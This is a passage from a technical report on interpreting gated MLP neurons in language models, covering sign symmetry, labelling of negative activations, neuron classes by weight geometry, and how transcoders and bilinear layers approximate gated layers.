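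The other source is the multiplication in a gated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze point out that strong activations can have either sign, because the linear input can be strongly negative while the gate value is large and positive. The table shows the four combinations of signs for a SwiGLU neuron.

| Gate vector · x | Gate value | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.858 | 2 | 5.7 |
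| 3 | 2.858 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −2 | 0.54 |

In the last row the activation is positive although the gate value is negative, so you can't tell from the activation's sign whether the gate value was positive or negative. The activation's size is a better clue. If the gate vector's dot product is −1, the linear input has to be about −21 to produce an activation of 5.7, so the strongest activations of either sign will mostly come from positive gate values.

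For a gated neuron, the choice of which end to call positive is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze note that one can reverse the signs of both the input vector and the output vector without changing what the neuron does:

    SiLU(w_gate · x) × (−w_in · x) × (−w_out) = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

If a neuron's activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign, the neuron still adds the same thing to the residual stream on every token, but the texts that had the highest activations now have the lowest. A researcher who labels neurons only from their positive activations would give the original and reversed neurons different labels, even though they behave identically.

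A plain neuron does not have this symmetry. If its pre-activation is 3, GELU gives 2.996. Reversing the input vector makes the pre-activation −3 and the activation −0.004, so reversing the output vector as well does not restore the original contribution. The gate vector of a SwiGLU neuron cannot be reversed this way either, because SiLU(3) is 2.858 but SiLU(−3) is −0.142.

Random starting weights are equally likely to produce either version of a gated neuron, and ordinary training affects both in the same way. Given this symmetry, if one end of a neuron's activation range matters more, it should be the negative end in about half of all cases, and a label based only on positive activations would miss it.

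### Labels for both ends

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce used both positive and negative activations to label all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran chat logs and web text through the model and collected two sets of texts for each neuron, one with the most positive activations and one with the most negative. A language model proposed 25 descriptions for each set. A second model predicted the activations from each description, and the team kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

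The texts that activate a neuron most positively and most negatively are often related. One neuron has its most negative activations on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive on texts that mention the Eastern Sierra and the east coast. The positive texts alone would suggest a neuron for "east", and someone who read only those would miss that it also responds to the Pacific Northwest.

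On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. But for each end of a neuron's activation range, the test used the 20 held-out texts with the strongest activations and only five random ones, so a high score shows little about the values in between. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and sometimes found that a neuron mattered for a behaviour while its activation was well below the range they had described.

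In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied the values in between. Their "neurons" are entries of the hidden state that passes between layers, not MLP neurons, so the comparison is indirect. In Llama 3.2 3B, each news topic tended to occupy its own range of an entry's values. For one entry, articles about microprocessors produced values near the middle of the technology range, while articles that mixed technology with business, such as one about subscription plans, produced higher values in that range. Changing an entry only when its value was in a chosen topic's range did less damage to other topics than removing the entry altogether, by up to 14 percentage points in Llama.

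In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer, they picked out 23 with especially meaningful Transluce descriptions. Thirteen of the 23 carry a minus sign, which apparently refers to the description of the negative end. That is close to the half that the symmetry predicts, though the sample is small and hand-picked.

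One of the thirteen is neuron 8079 in layer 23, whose description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Someone who searched for "capital" in a list of labels for neurons' positive activations could have missed this neuron.

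Researchers can also describe neurons without looking for their highest activations. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by the absolute value of the activation times its gradient, so strongly negative activations count as much as strongly positive ones. They grouped neurons that often ranked high on the same prompts, then removed groups to find the prompts on which the prediction changed. After the article "an", one group of six neurons makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting these six neurons to zero usually changed the prediction a great deal, while setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged. So far the method covers a minority of text, with groups of up to 128 neurons accounting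 for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts.

Other recent methods still focus on one side. *NEX* (2026), which uses neuron activity to choose among a model's chains of reasoning, records the top 2,000 MLP activations on each token in Qwen3 models and counts a neuron as active if its value is above zero. Unless the recorded values are absolute, a neuron with an activation of −5.7 does not count. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) derives descriptions from a neuron's weights, but it tests its descriptions of gate vectors by asking a language model to pick the right one from five, using texts drawn from the 1,000 that activate the vector most. This tests the description where the gate value is large, but not in the dip.

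### Clamping only the negative pre-activations

Even two-ended labels contain almost no information about the dip, because the extreme activations at both ends come mostly from positive gate values. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues tested whether models use the dip. They studied the SwiGLU models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and the GELU models of the Pythia family. In the SwiGLU models, "pre-activation" means the gate vector's dot product with x.

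They concentrated on a small set of unusual neurons. For every neuron, they recorded the pre-activation on each token of a Wikipedia text collection and rescaled the values to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then compared the rescaled values with a standard normal distribution using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The neurons with the largest distances are called Wasserstein neurons. The top 1% in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B is about 143 neurons.

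These neurons tend to have extra peaks among their negative pre-activations, though the pattern is weaker in OPT, which uses ReLU. These neurons also separate nearly identical inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this by comparing the distance between pairs of inputs with the distance between the resulting pre-activations. In each layer of Llama, they compared the top 1% of neurons by this measure with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. Of the neurons in either group, 67 to 83% were in both. Selecting neurons by separation instead of Wasserstein distance led to the same main result.

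The intervention on the selected neurons is small:

    a ← max(a, 0)

Here a is the pre-activation. Positive values stay the same. In a gated neuron, a negative value becomes zero, which makes the whole activation zero regardless of the sign of the linear input. The experiment therefore removes both lower rows in the table of four cases, including the one with a positive activation.

Clamping 2% of neurons this way doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen. Clamping randomly chosen neurons the same way raised perplexity far less. A rise in perplexity only shows that a model has become worse at predicting text, so the team ran a second comparison. They clamped neurons in order of Wasserstein distance, smallest first, until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the top 1%. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35 to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

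They then tested the models on grammar and on other abilities. The grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model is right when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The other tests are eight multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of science, common sense and reading. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost (negative numbers are gains), with the eight benchmarks averaged.

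| Model | Test | Top 1% by Wasserstein distance | Perplexity-matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 3.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| | TSE | 29.2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| | Eight other benchmarks | 3.9 | 10.6 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| | TSE | 30.0 | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| | Eight other benchmarks | 1.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| | TSE | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
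| | Eight other benchmarks | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons hurts grammar much more than the matched control does, while the control hurts the other benchmarks more. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowers both models' accuracy on TSE to about 55%, close to guessing. In Qwen, it also hurts grammar more than the control does, but it hurts the other benchmarks slightly more too. In every model, the losses are much smaller on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar than TSE. The damage in Llama is concentrated in certain constructions, such as ellipsis, subject–verb agreement, and words like "ever" that normally need a negative context. Clamping only the first four layers raised the error on such words by about 20 percentage points.

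A neuron in Pythia 1.4B illustrates how GELU's dip below zero could help separate similar inputs. Kong and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and found the ten that neuron 5176 separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but to different degrees. GELU gives the less negative one a noticeable negative activation and brings the other close to zero. Neither token would appear in a list of the neuron's highest activations.

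### How much depends on the negative side

The positive side still carries more information, even in these neurons. Kong and colleagues found that setting the Wasserstein neurons' positive pre-activations to zero did more damage than clamping the negative ones. Clamping a random 1% of neurons barely changed any score, so the dip matters little in a single typical neuron, though it matters more when many neurons lose it together. Clamping the matched controls, which were the neurons with the least unusual distributions, still lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores on the general benchmarks by 8 to 11 points.

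The largest effect came from reversing the sign of the negative gate values instead of setting them to zero. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information, because the reversal preserves the size of each value. But reversing −0.2 changes it by 0.4, while setting it to zero changes it by only 0.2, so some of the extra damage is to be expected.

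A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 to the average log-loss per token, while raising it from 6.50 to 2,277 adds 5.86, about eight times as much. If the increase in loss grew with the square of the change, doubling the change would multiply the increase by four. But loss may not grow this way for changes of this size.

Reversing signs also damages networks that have nothing to do with grammar. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the signs of a random 20% of hidden values in image classifiers, and accuracy fell to about chance with each of four activation functions, including SiLU and GELU. When they kept every sign and replaced every magnitude with a random number, one network still reached 93 to 95% accuracy, but keeping all the signs makes this a much gentler test. So the jump to 2,277 shows that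 the model is sensitive to these values, but evidence for a link with grammar has to come from the clamping experiments.

In those experiments, clamping removed the differences among a neuron's negative gate values but also raised its average gate value. As with zero ablation, the change in average may contribute to the effect. The matched control only partly rules this out, because ordinary neurons' averages may shift by different amounts. Replacing each neuron's negative gate values with their own average would remove the differences without changing the neuron's overall average. Kong and colleagues tried three other changes to the activation function, but not this one. If grammar still suffered with this replacement, the case that models use differences within the dip would be considerably stronger.

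One might ask instead whether a model needs large positive gate values. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced SiLU in the gated layer with a function that has no large values on either side:

    MemGLU gate(g) = c × tanh(g) / cosh(g)

The function rises to a peak at g = 0.88 and then falls towards zero. For negative g, it gives the same values with a minus sign. The researchers trained language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters from scratch, three times with each function. With the new function, the final loss was 0.11% lower in the smaller models and 0.12% higher in the larger ones.

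Models already trained with SwiGLU depend on the gate's large positive values. In the 30-million-parameter models, 5% of the gate's inputs were above 0.88, but they produced 55% of the total squared activation. Removing the upper part of the gate function after training raised the loss by 0.96, from about 3.55. Capping that part, which keeps the values positive but limits their size, raised the loss by 0.12.

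The positive side dominates in SwiGLU models because they were trained with a gate function that allows large values only on that side. At this small scale, a model can learn equally well with a gate whose two sides are mirror images. The sign of the gate value in such a model is arbitrary, because reversing the gate vector and the input vector together changes nothing. A researcher would therefore have no reason to expect positive gate values to matter more than negative ones.

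### Which neuron labels are in doubt

For GPT-2, the neglect of negative activations is a minor reason to doubt the labels from Bills and colleagues. GPT-2's neurons are not gated, so their highest activations include all their large contributions, and the labels miss only the small negative outputs that GELU produces. Those outputs could matter for a small group of neurons, like the Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues found in Pythia. Pythia also uses GELU, but they did not test GPT-2. A more serious problem is that many of the labels predict even the positive activations poorly, as their low average score shows.

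Labels for gated neurons are much more doubtful if they are based only on positive activations, because which end of a neuron's range is positive depends on the random starting weights. Counts of gated neurons with activations above zero are doubtful for the same reason. The problem is less serious for the language-specific neurons that Tang and colleagues found in LLaMA-2, because the rule for finding them uses the sign of the gate value, not of the activation.

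For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the labels from Choi and colleagues cover both positive and negative activations, and anyone using them should check which sign the neuron's activation has on their text. No model appears to have comparable labels for the dip. Kong and colleagues examined a handful of neurons in one layer of Pythia 1.4B by hand. One separates "and" from other words, another separates punctuation, and another separates numbers. They suggest that part-of-speech statistics could be a starting point for automating this work, but they did not automate it.

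Covering a gated neuron fully would require collecting texts separately for each of the four sign combinations, including moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Otherwise the examples would rarely include the two combinations with a negative gate value. None of these studies reports that labelling the negative side overturned an earlier conclusion about a model, but few researchers have checked.

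## Describing a unit by one input direction and one output direction

Researchers can describe a neuron by its weights instead of labelling it from example texts, using one vector for what it responds to and another for what it adds to the residual stream. They first tested this description on ReLU neurons, where it works. A gated neuron also has a gate vector, so its response depends on two directions at once. The two-vector description is still common in work on gated models, partly because standard sparse autoencoders and transcoders consist of ReLU units with one input vector each.

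### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared an MLP layer to a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. Leaving out the biases, they wrote the layer as

    MLP(x) = Σ_i ReLU(k_i · x) v_i

The key k_i is the input vector of neuron i, and the value v_i is its output vector. "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that the value favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

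"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether individual neurons respond to recognizable patterns in text. It used a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of ten random neurons per layer, it collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated the neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Most patterns in the lower layers were shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

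The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the output matrix to find its highest-scoring token, and compared it with the token that followed the text that most strongly activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the share of matches rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

This description fits ReLU neurons well because the activation depends on x only through its dot product with the key, and never falls when the dot product rises. The texts with the highest activations therefore have the largest dot products, and what they have in common is evidence about the key. The activation is also never negative, so the neuron never subtracts its value vector. GELU neurons have a single input vector too, so the description also fits them, except that their activations dip slightly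 below zero when the dot product is negative.

Recent work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same formula, with one input vector per neuron.

### What the gate changes

The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is SiLU(g) × u, where g is the dot product of the gate vector with x, and u is the linear input, w_in · x.

The direction to which the neuron is most sensitive changes from token to token. If x changes by a small vector δ, the activation changes by approximately

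    plain neuron:   f′(w_in · x) (w_in · δ)
    gated neuron:   SiLU′(g) u (w_gate · δ) + SiLU(g) (w_in · δ)

In a plain neuron, only the part of δ along the input vector affects the activation, whatever the text. If a gated neuron has perpendicular gate and input vectors of length 1, its sensitivity at g = 3 and u = 2 is 2.18 along the gate vector and 2.86 along the input vector. If u is −2 instead, the sensitivity along the gate vector is −2.18, so a change that raised the activation when u was 2 now lowers it. If u is 0, a small change along the gate vector has no effect.

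Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, used this kind of sensitivity, averaged over many tokens, to study whether a neuron's output counteracts or reinforces the direction it responds to. In the GELU models they trained, which had up to 405 million parameters, the input and output vectors alone were enough to determine this. In the largest of these models, 83% of neurons counteract the direction they respond to, compared with half before training. In a gated model, the calculation also includes the average gate value. Because this value can be negative, relying on the input and output vectors alone can give the wrong answer.

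### Six classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze classified gated neurons by comparing their three vectors. They studied twelve models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. For every neuron, they calculated the cosine between each pair of vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite directions. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5. This threshold is a loose standard for similarity but far above the level expected by chance, since the absolute cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 entries is typically about 0.016.

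The six classes depend on how a neuron's output vector relates to its gate and input vectors. The sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors does not matter, because flipping the signs of the input and output vectors together leaves the neuron's function unchanged. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo 7B.

| Class | Input and output vectors | Gate and output vectors | Share of neurons |
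|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar or opposite | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Similar or opposite | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Similar or opposite | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | 54.6% |

An enrichment neuron adds more of a direction already in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. In the conditional classes, this effect depends on a different direction, the gate vector. Suppose the input and output vectors represent "review" as the next word, and the gate vector represents the expectation of a verb. When a verb is expected, a conditional enrichment neuron makes "review" more likely if the stream already promotes it, and less likely if the stream suppresses it. In a proportional change neuron, the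 gate and output vectors share a direction, and the linear input determines how much of that direction the neuron adds or subtracts.

In all twelve models, conditional enrichment is the most common class after orthogonal output in the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama 3.2 3B, about half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 are in classes other than orthogonal output, compared with a quarter in the whole model. More than 80% of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add related information, such as Dublin when the residual stream contains Ireland, and that depletion neurons later remove what is not needed for the prediction. They left ablation tests of this idea to future work.

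In older models such as GPT-2, neurons with opposite input and output vectors are mostly in the earlier layers, whereas in Llama they are mostly in the later ones. A researcher who expected Llama to follow the GPT-2 pattern would therefore look in the wrong layers.

The boundaries between classes are gradual. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class have positive cosines below 0.5, so they still lean towards enrichment. Cosines close to 1 are rare, so even an enrichment neuron usually adds something related, but not identical, to what it responds to.

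### Double checking

In individual neurons, Gerstner and Schütze often found that the gate and input vectors related to the same concept, which they call double checking. They found this even though the two vectors are close to perpendicular in most neurons, which would suggest that they respond to unrelated things.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the gate vector be (1, 0), the input vector (0, 1) and the direction of a concept (1, 1). The gate and input vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. A strong positive activation requires both entries of x to be positive, which is true in a quarter of the plane. If the gate and input vectors were both (1, 0), half the plane would qualify, so the neuron is more selective when they are perpendicular.

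A description based on only the gate vector or only the input vector is too broad because it leaves out the other vector's condition. A low cosine similarity between the two vectors is not evidence that a neuron combines two different concepts.

### A neuron that reverses its behaviour

Gerstner and Schütze closely examined six neurons, including neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo 7B. Its output vector points away from the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. Its gate vector also points away from "again", but its input vector points towards it. The cosine between the input and output vectors is −0.85, which makes neuron 9634 a depletion neuron.

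Suppose the residual stream contains strong evidence against "again", so that g is 2 and the linear input is −1.5. The gate value is then 1.76 and the activation is −2.6. The neuron therefore makes "again" more likely, which weakens the evidence against it, as expected from a depletion neuron.

Now suppose that "again" is mildly expected, for example after the word "once". The gate vector points away from "again", so g is slightly negative, say −1, and the linear input is 1.5. The gate value is −0.27 and the activation is −0.4. The neuron makes "again" more likely here as well, but the stream already favoured the word, so a neuron classified as depletion has strengthened what was already there. The numbers are illustrative, but Gerstner and Schütze found this reversal on real text.

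When "again" is likely, the neuron makes a small contribution in favour of the word. Treating SiLU as ReLU hides this contribution, because the gate value becomes zero and the neuron appears to be off.

The ReLU reading also fails for neuron 10972 in layer 30, which affects the word "when". Its recorded activations range from −6.1 to 2.7, and the negative ones make "when" more likely. Someone who looked only at positive activations would conclude that the neuron suppresses the word. The gate vector alone would not correct this mistake, because it mainly indicates that "when" is not yet expected, which is true of most text. The input vector also indicates that the text concerns time. Many of the strongest activations are on the word "at" where the phrase should be "at once".

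In the other four case studies, the strongest positive activation is at least five times as large as the strongest negative one, so the ReLU reading gives a reasonable first description. One of these neurons makes "well" more likely after "Oh", and another makes "there" more likely after "here or". All six neurons are in the last four layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them because their output vectors clearly matched particular words. These case studies therefore cannot show how often the ReLU reading fails in general.

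### When weakly negative gate values add up

One neuron with a weakly negative gate value contributes little, but a layer has thousands of such neurons. This undermines at least one published interpretation.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that what a layer adds to the residual stream tends to point against what the previous layer added. The average cosine between the two was about −0.2 in five of seven model families. They suggested that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly.

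Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a simpler cause in gated models. In the ten models they studied, between 62% and 83% of gate values on a typical token are negative. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons have an output vector that points at least slightly the same way as the input vector. When such a neuron's gate value is negative, the neuron subtracts a little of the direction it responds to. Together these neurons cause the MLP layer to weaken most directions in its input, although it amplifies some. On average, the layer subtracts between 15% and 46% of a direction that an earlier layer added.

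If the next MLP layer were rejecting particular features, it should weaken the previous layer's actual contribution more than an unrelated one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the previous layer's actual contribution with what that layer had added at a different token. In all ten models, the next MLP layer weakened the contribution from the other token slightly more.

They also trained Qwen2.5 0.5B for another 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function, SiLU. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions rose from −0.18 to 0.02, while the same training with ordinary SiLU left it at −0.17. The altered model was worse at predicting text, with a loss of 2.89 compared with 2.72, but a separate test suggests that this did not cause the change in cosine. In all ten models, setting the smallest half of the gate values to zero weakened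 the cancellation. Setting randomly chosen positive gate values to zero left it almost unchanged, even when this raised the loss by the same amount.

The cancellation is real, but it is poor evidence that a model rejects particular features. Layers may still reject some features, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured directions in the residual stream, not recognizable features. The cancellation also helps explain why the cosines have opposite signs in plain and gated models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, an MLP layer counteracts its input mainly through active neurons whose input and output vectors are opposite. In a gated layer, neurons whose vectors are similar can have the same effect when their gate values are negative.

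### Transcoders and autoencoders use one input vector per feature

A basic transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer that Geva and colleagues studied, but is wider and sparser. Each feature's encoder vector acts as the key, and its decoder vector acts as the value. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, none of which has gated neurons.

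The single encoder vector has a practical advantage. Let z_i be the activation of an earlier feature, d_i its decoder vector and e_j the encoder vector of a later feature. The direct contribution of the earlier feature to the later one is

    z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only z_i depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights, so a researcher can calculate in advance which features can influence each other. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied encoder vectors by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one GPT-2 feature, endings such as "owsky" and "kowski" scored highest, which suggested that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

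Gated neurons do not allow this separation. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately g × u. If an earlier feature adds s times a vector d to x, the activation becomes

    (g + s w_gate·d)(u + s w_in·d)
      = gu + s [u (w_gate·d) + g (w_in·d)] + s² (w_gate·d)(w_in·d)

The effect of d now depends on g and u, and therefore on everything else in the residual stream. A transcoder restores the simple formula by replacing this product with a sum of ReLU features. To see what that costs, rewrite the product as a difference of two squares:

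    g u = ¼ (g + u)² − ¼ (g − u)²

ReLU units that share one direction can only produce a line made of straight segments. With four equal segments joined at points on the curve, the largest error in approximating t² between 0 and 4 is 0.25. Doubling the number of segments to eight divides that error by four, to 0.0625. One ReGLU neuron with identical gate and input vectors produces t² exactly for positive t. According to *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026), doubling the number of parameters divides the error of a plain MLP by four and that of a gated MLP by eight.

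Training also penalizes transcoders for having many features active at once, and a separate feature for each common combination of inputs may reduce that penalty. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe something similar in Anthropic's transcoders, which split addition into features that work like entries in a lookup table. For example, one feature represents "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", the last digit of the sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9. A full table for last digits has 100 such pairs. Lindsey and colleagues consider this description accurate in a sense but inefficient, because other work suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a few simple transformations can do the arithmetic.

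Gates may not have caused this splitting. Anthropic does not disclose whether its models have gated MLP layers, and a sparse set of ReLU features might also split addition in a model without gates.

Sparse autoencoders have the same kind of units, but they only reconstruct a vector, so they do not have to approximate the product. They still need two features for any quantity that can be positive or negative, because each feature can only add its decoder vector.

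### Many transcoder features are copies of gated neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines how well one-direction units describe gated layers in practice, using thirteen public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It treats each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. A strong positive activation needs g and u both to be large, so the positive unit's encoder vector is the sum of the gate and input vectors. The negative unit uses their difference.

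Many transcoder features were close copies of individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine above 0.6 with a single neuron's input and output vectors, respectively. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, 37% of features were copies, and they accounted for 83% of feature activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the shares were 6% and 58%. Copies were much less common in early layers. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, the matched neurons had a median of two copies each, usually one for each sign.

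The remaining features describe the layer's local behaviour poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the original layer responded to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means the responses were identical apart from size. In Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, so even it is a rough guide to how the layer would respond to a change. The copies alone scored about the same, and the remaining features alone scored only about 0.05.

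Shabalin and Piotrowski's account of addition differs from Anthropic's. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose activations rise and fall periodically as the numbers increase. In three transcoders for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features that copied these neurons. These were the only features with a strong effect on the answer, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A transcoder can therefore preserve the model's own method of addition instead of breaking it into a lookup table.

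One direction for each sign is a good approximation only for strong activations. Take a neuron whose gate and input vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and three inputs for which g + u is 6:

| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 6.5 | −0.5 | −3.2 |

A unit that depends only on the sum cannot distinguish these inputs, although the last one reverses the neuron's effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly studied the 50 or so strongest activations on each token. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test texts came from the top of the activation range, but they did clearly worse when the texts came from the whole range.

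Some useful features also don't match any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs. For 76% of them, they found a transcoder feature that was active on the pair in the text that activated it most strongly, but they found almost no neurons like this. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, while transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clearer representation of "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

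### Alternatives that keep the product or the sign

One option is to train models that are easier to analyse, such as models with bilinear layers. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the nonlinear function, so its activations are exactly g × u. In Shazeer's tests, it did slightly worse than SwiGLU but better than ReLU. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report that Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) analysed bilinear layers directly from their weights.

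The algebra shows why this is possible. Choose a direction r in the output, such as the direction that favours a certain word. The amount of r that the layer adds is

    r · MLP(x) = Σ_i (r · w_out,i)(w_gate,i · x)(w_in,i · x) = Σ_k λ_k (e_k · x)²

The vectors e_k are perpendicular input directions, and the numbers λ_k measure how strongly each one raises or lowers r. Both come from the eigendecomposition of one symmetric matrix built from the weights. The result is exact for every input, so it requires no example texts. For a single neuron with perpendicular gate and input vectors of equal length, the two directions are the sum and difference that Shabalin and Piotrowski used as encoder vectors.

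Because of the square, a bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x, so each e_k identifies a line but not a direction along it. The larger problem is that the gated models compared at the start of this report all keep a nonlinear gate. The bilinear formula is a reasonable approximation for them when g is large and positive, but a bad one when g is negative. At g = −3, SiLU returns −0.14, while a bilinear layer would use −3.

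Lindsey and colleagues instead changed the tool that imitates the layer:

    f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Each term has a gate, φ(e_t · x − b_t), that determines when a linear map U_t V_t applies. The map can produce different outputs for different inputs, and the outputs can have either sign. A gated neuron has the same form, but its map has only one input vector and one output vector. With the same number of active units, the smallest versions of this tool reconstructed the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle layer better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In another model, the tool's responses to small input changes also matched those of the original layer better than the transcoders' responses did.

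The drawback is that a map has no single output vector to label. Some maps were hard to interpret or seemed redundant, such as a "France" map through which a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature. Lindsey and colleagues present the method as preliminary.

If a dictionary's features are signed, meaning they can have negative activations, one entry can replace two with opposite decoder vectors. This suits a quantity that varies along a line. A gated neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations also produce opposite outputs, but they come from roughly perpendicular input directions. A signed feature with one encoder vector can follow the neuron's linear input and get the sign right, but it then ignores the gate.

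Splitting the neuron into two units, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, avoids this problem for strong activations. They also initialized a transcoder with these units instead of random vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoder vectors resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner.

### What each vector still reveals

In gated models, a neuron can still only contribute a multiple of its output vector, whatever the text, so a researcher can still search these vectors for neurons able to affect a given word. The vector does not show whether the neuron will make the word more or less likely. Even before gates became common, output vectors had a limited link to the final prediction. In the ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied, a layer's top token matched none of its neurons' top tokens in at least 68% of cases.

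The input vector alone no longer shows when a gated neuron is active. For strong activations, the sum or difference of the input and gate vectors is a workable substitute, but weaker activations require calculating both g and u. Claims about what a gated neuron detects are therefore doubtful if they rest on a single weight vector. Labels based on the neuron's strongest activations of both signs are less affected, because the activation already includes both factors. Geva and colleagues' findings about keys still hold for their own model.

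A useful check on transcoder features is to train a second transcoder from a different random start. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with a million features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 features appeared in both transcoders, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

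## Treating the division in normalization as a constant

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers would like to split each logit into a sum of contributions, one from each head and neuron. The final normalization complicates this because it divides the whole stream by a number that depends on all the components. Researchers usually record that number during a normal run and then treat it as fixed.

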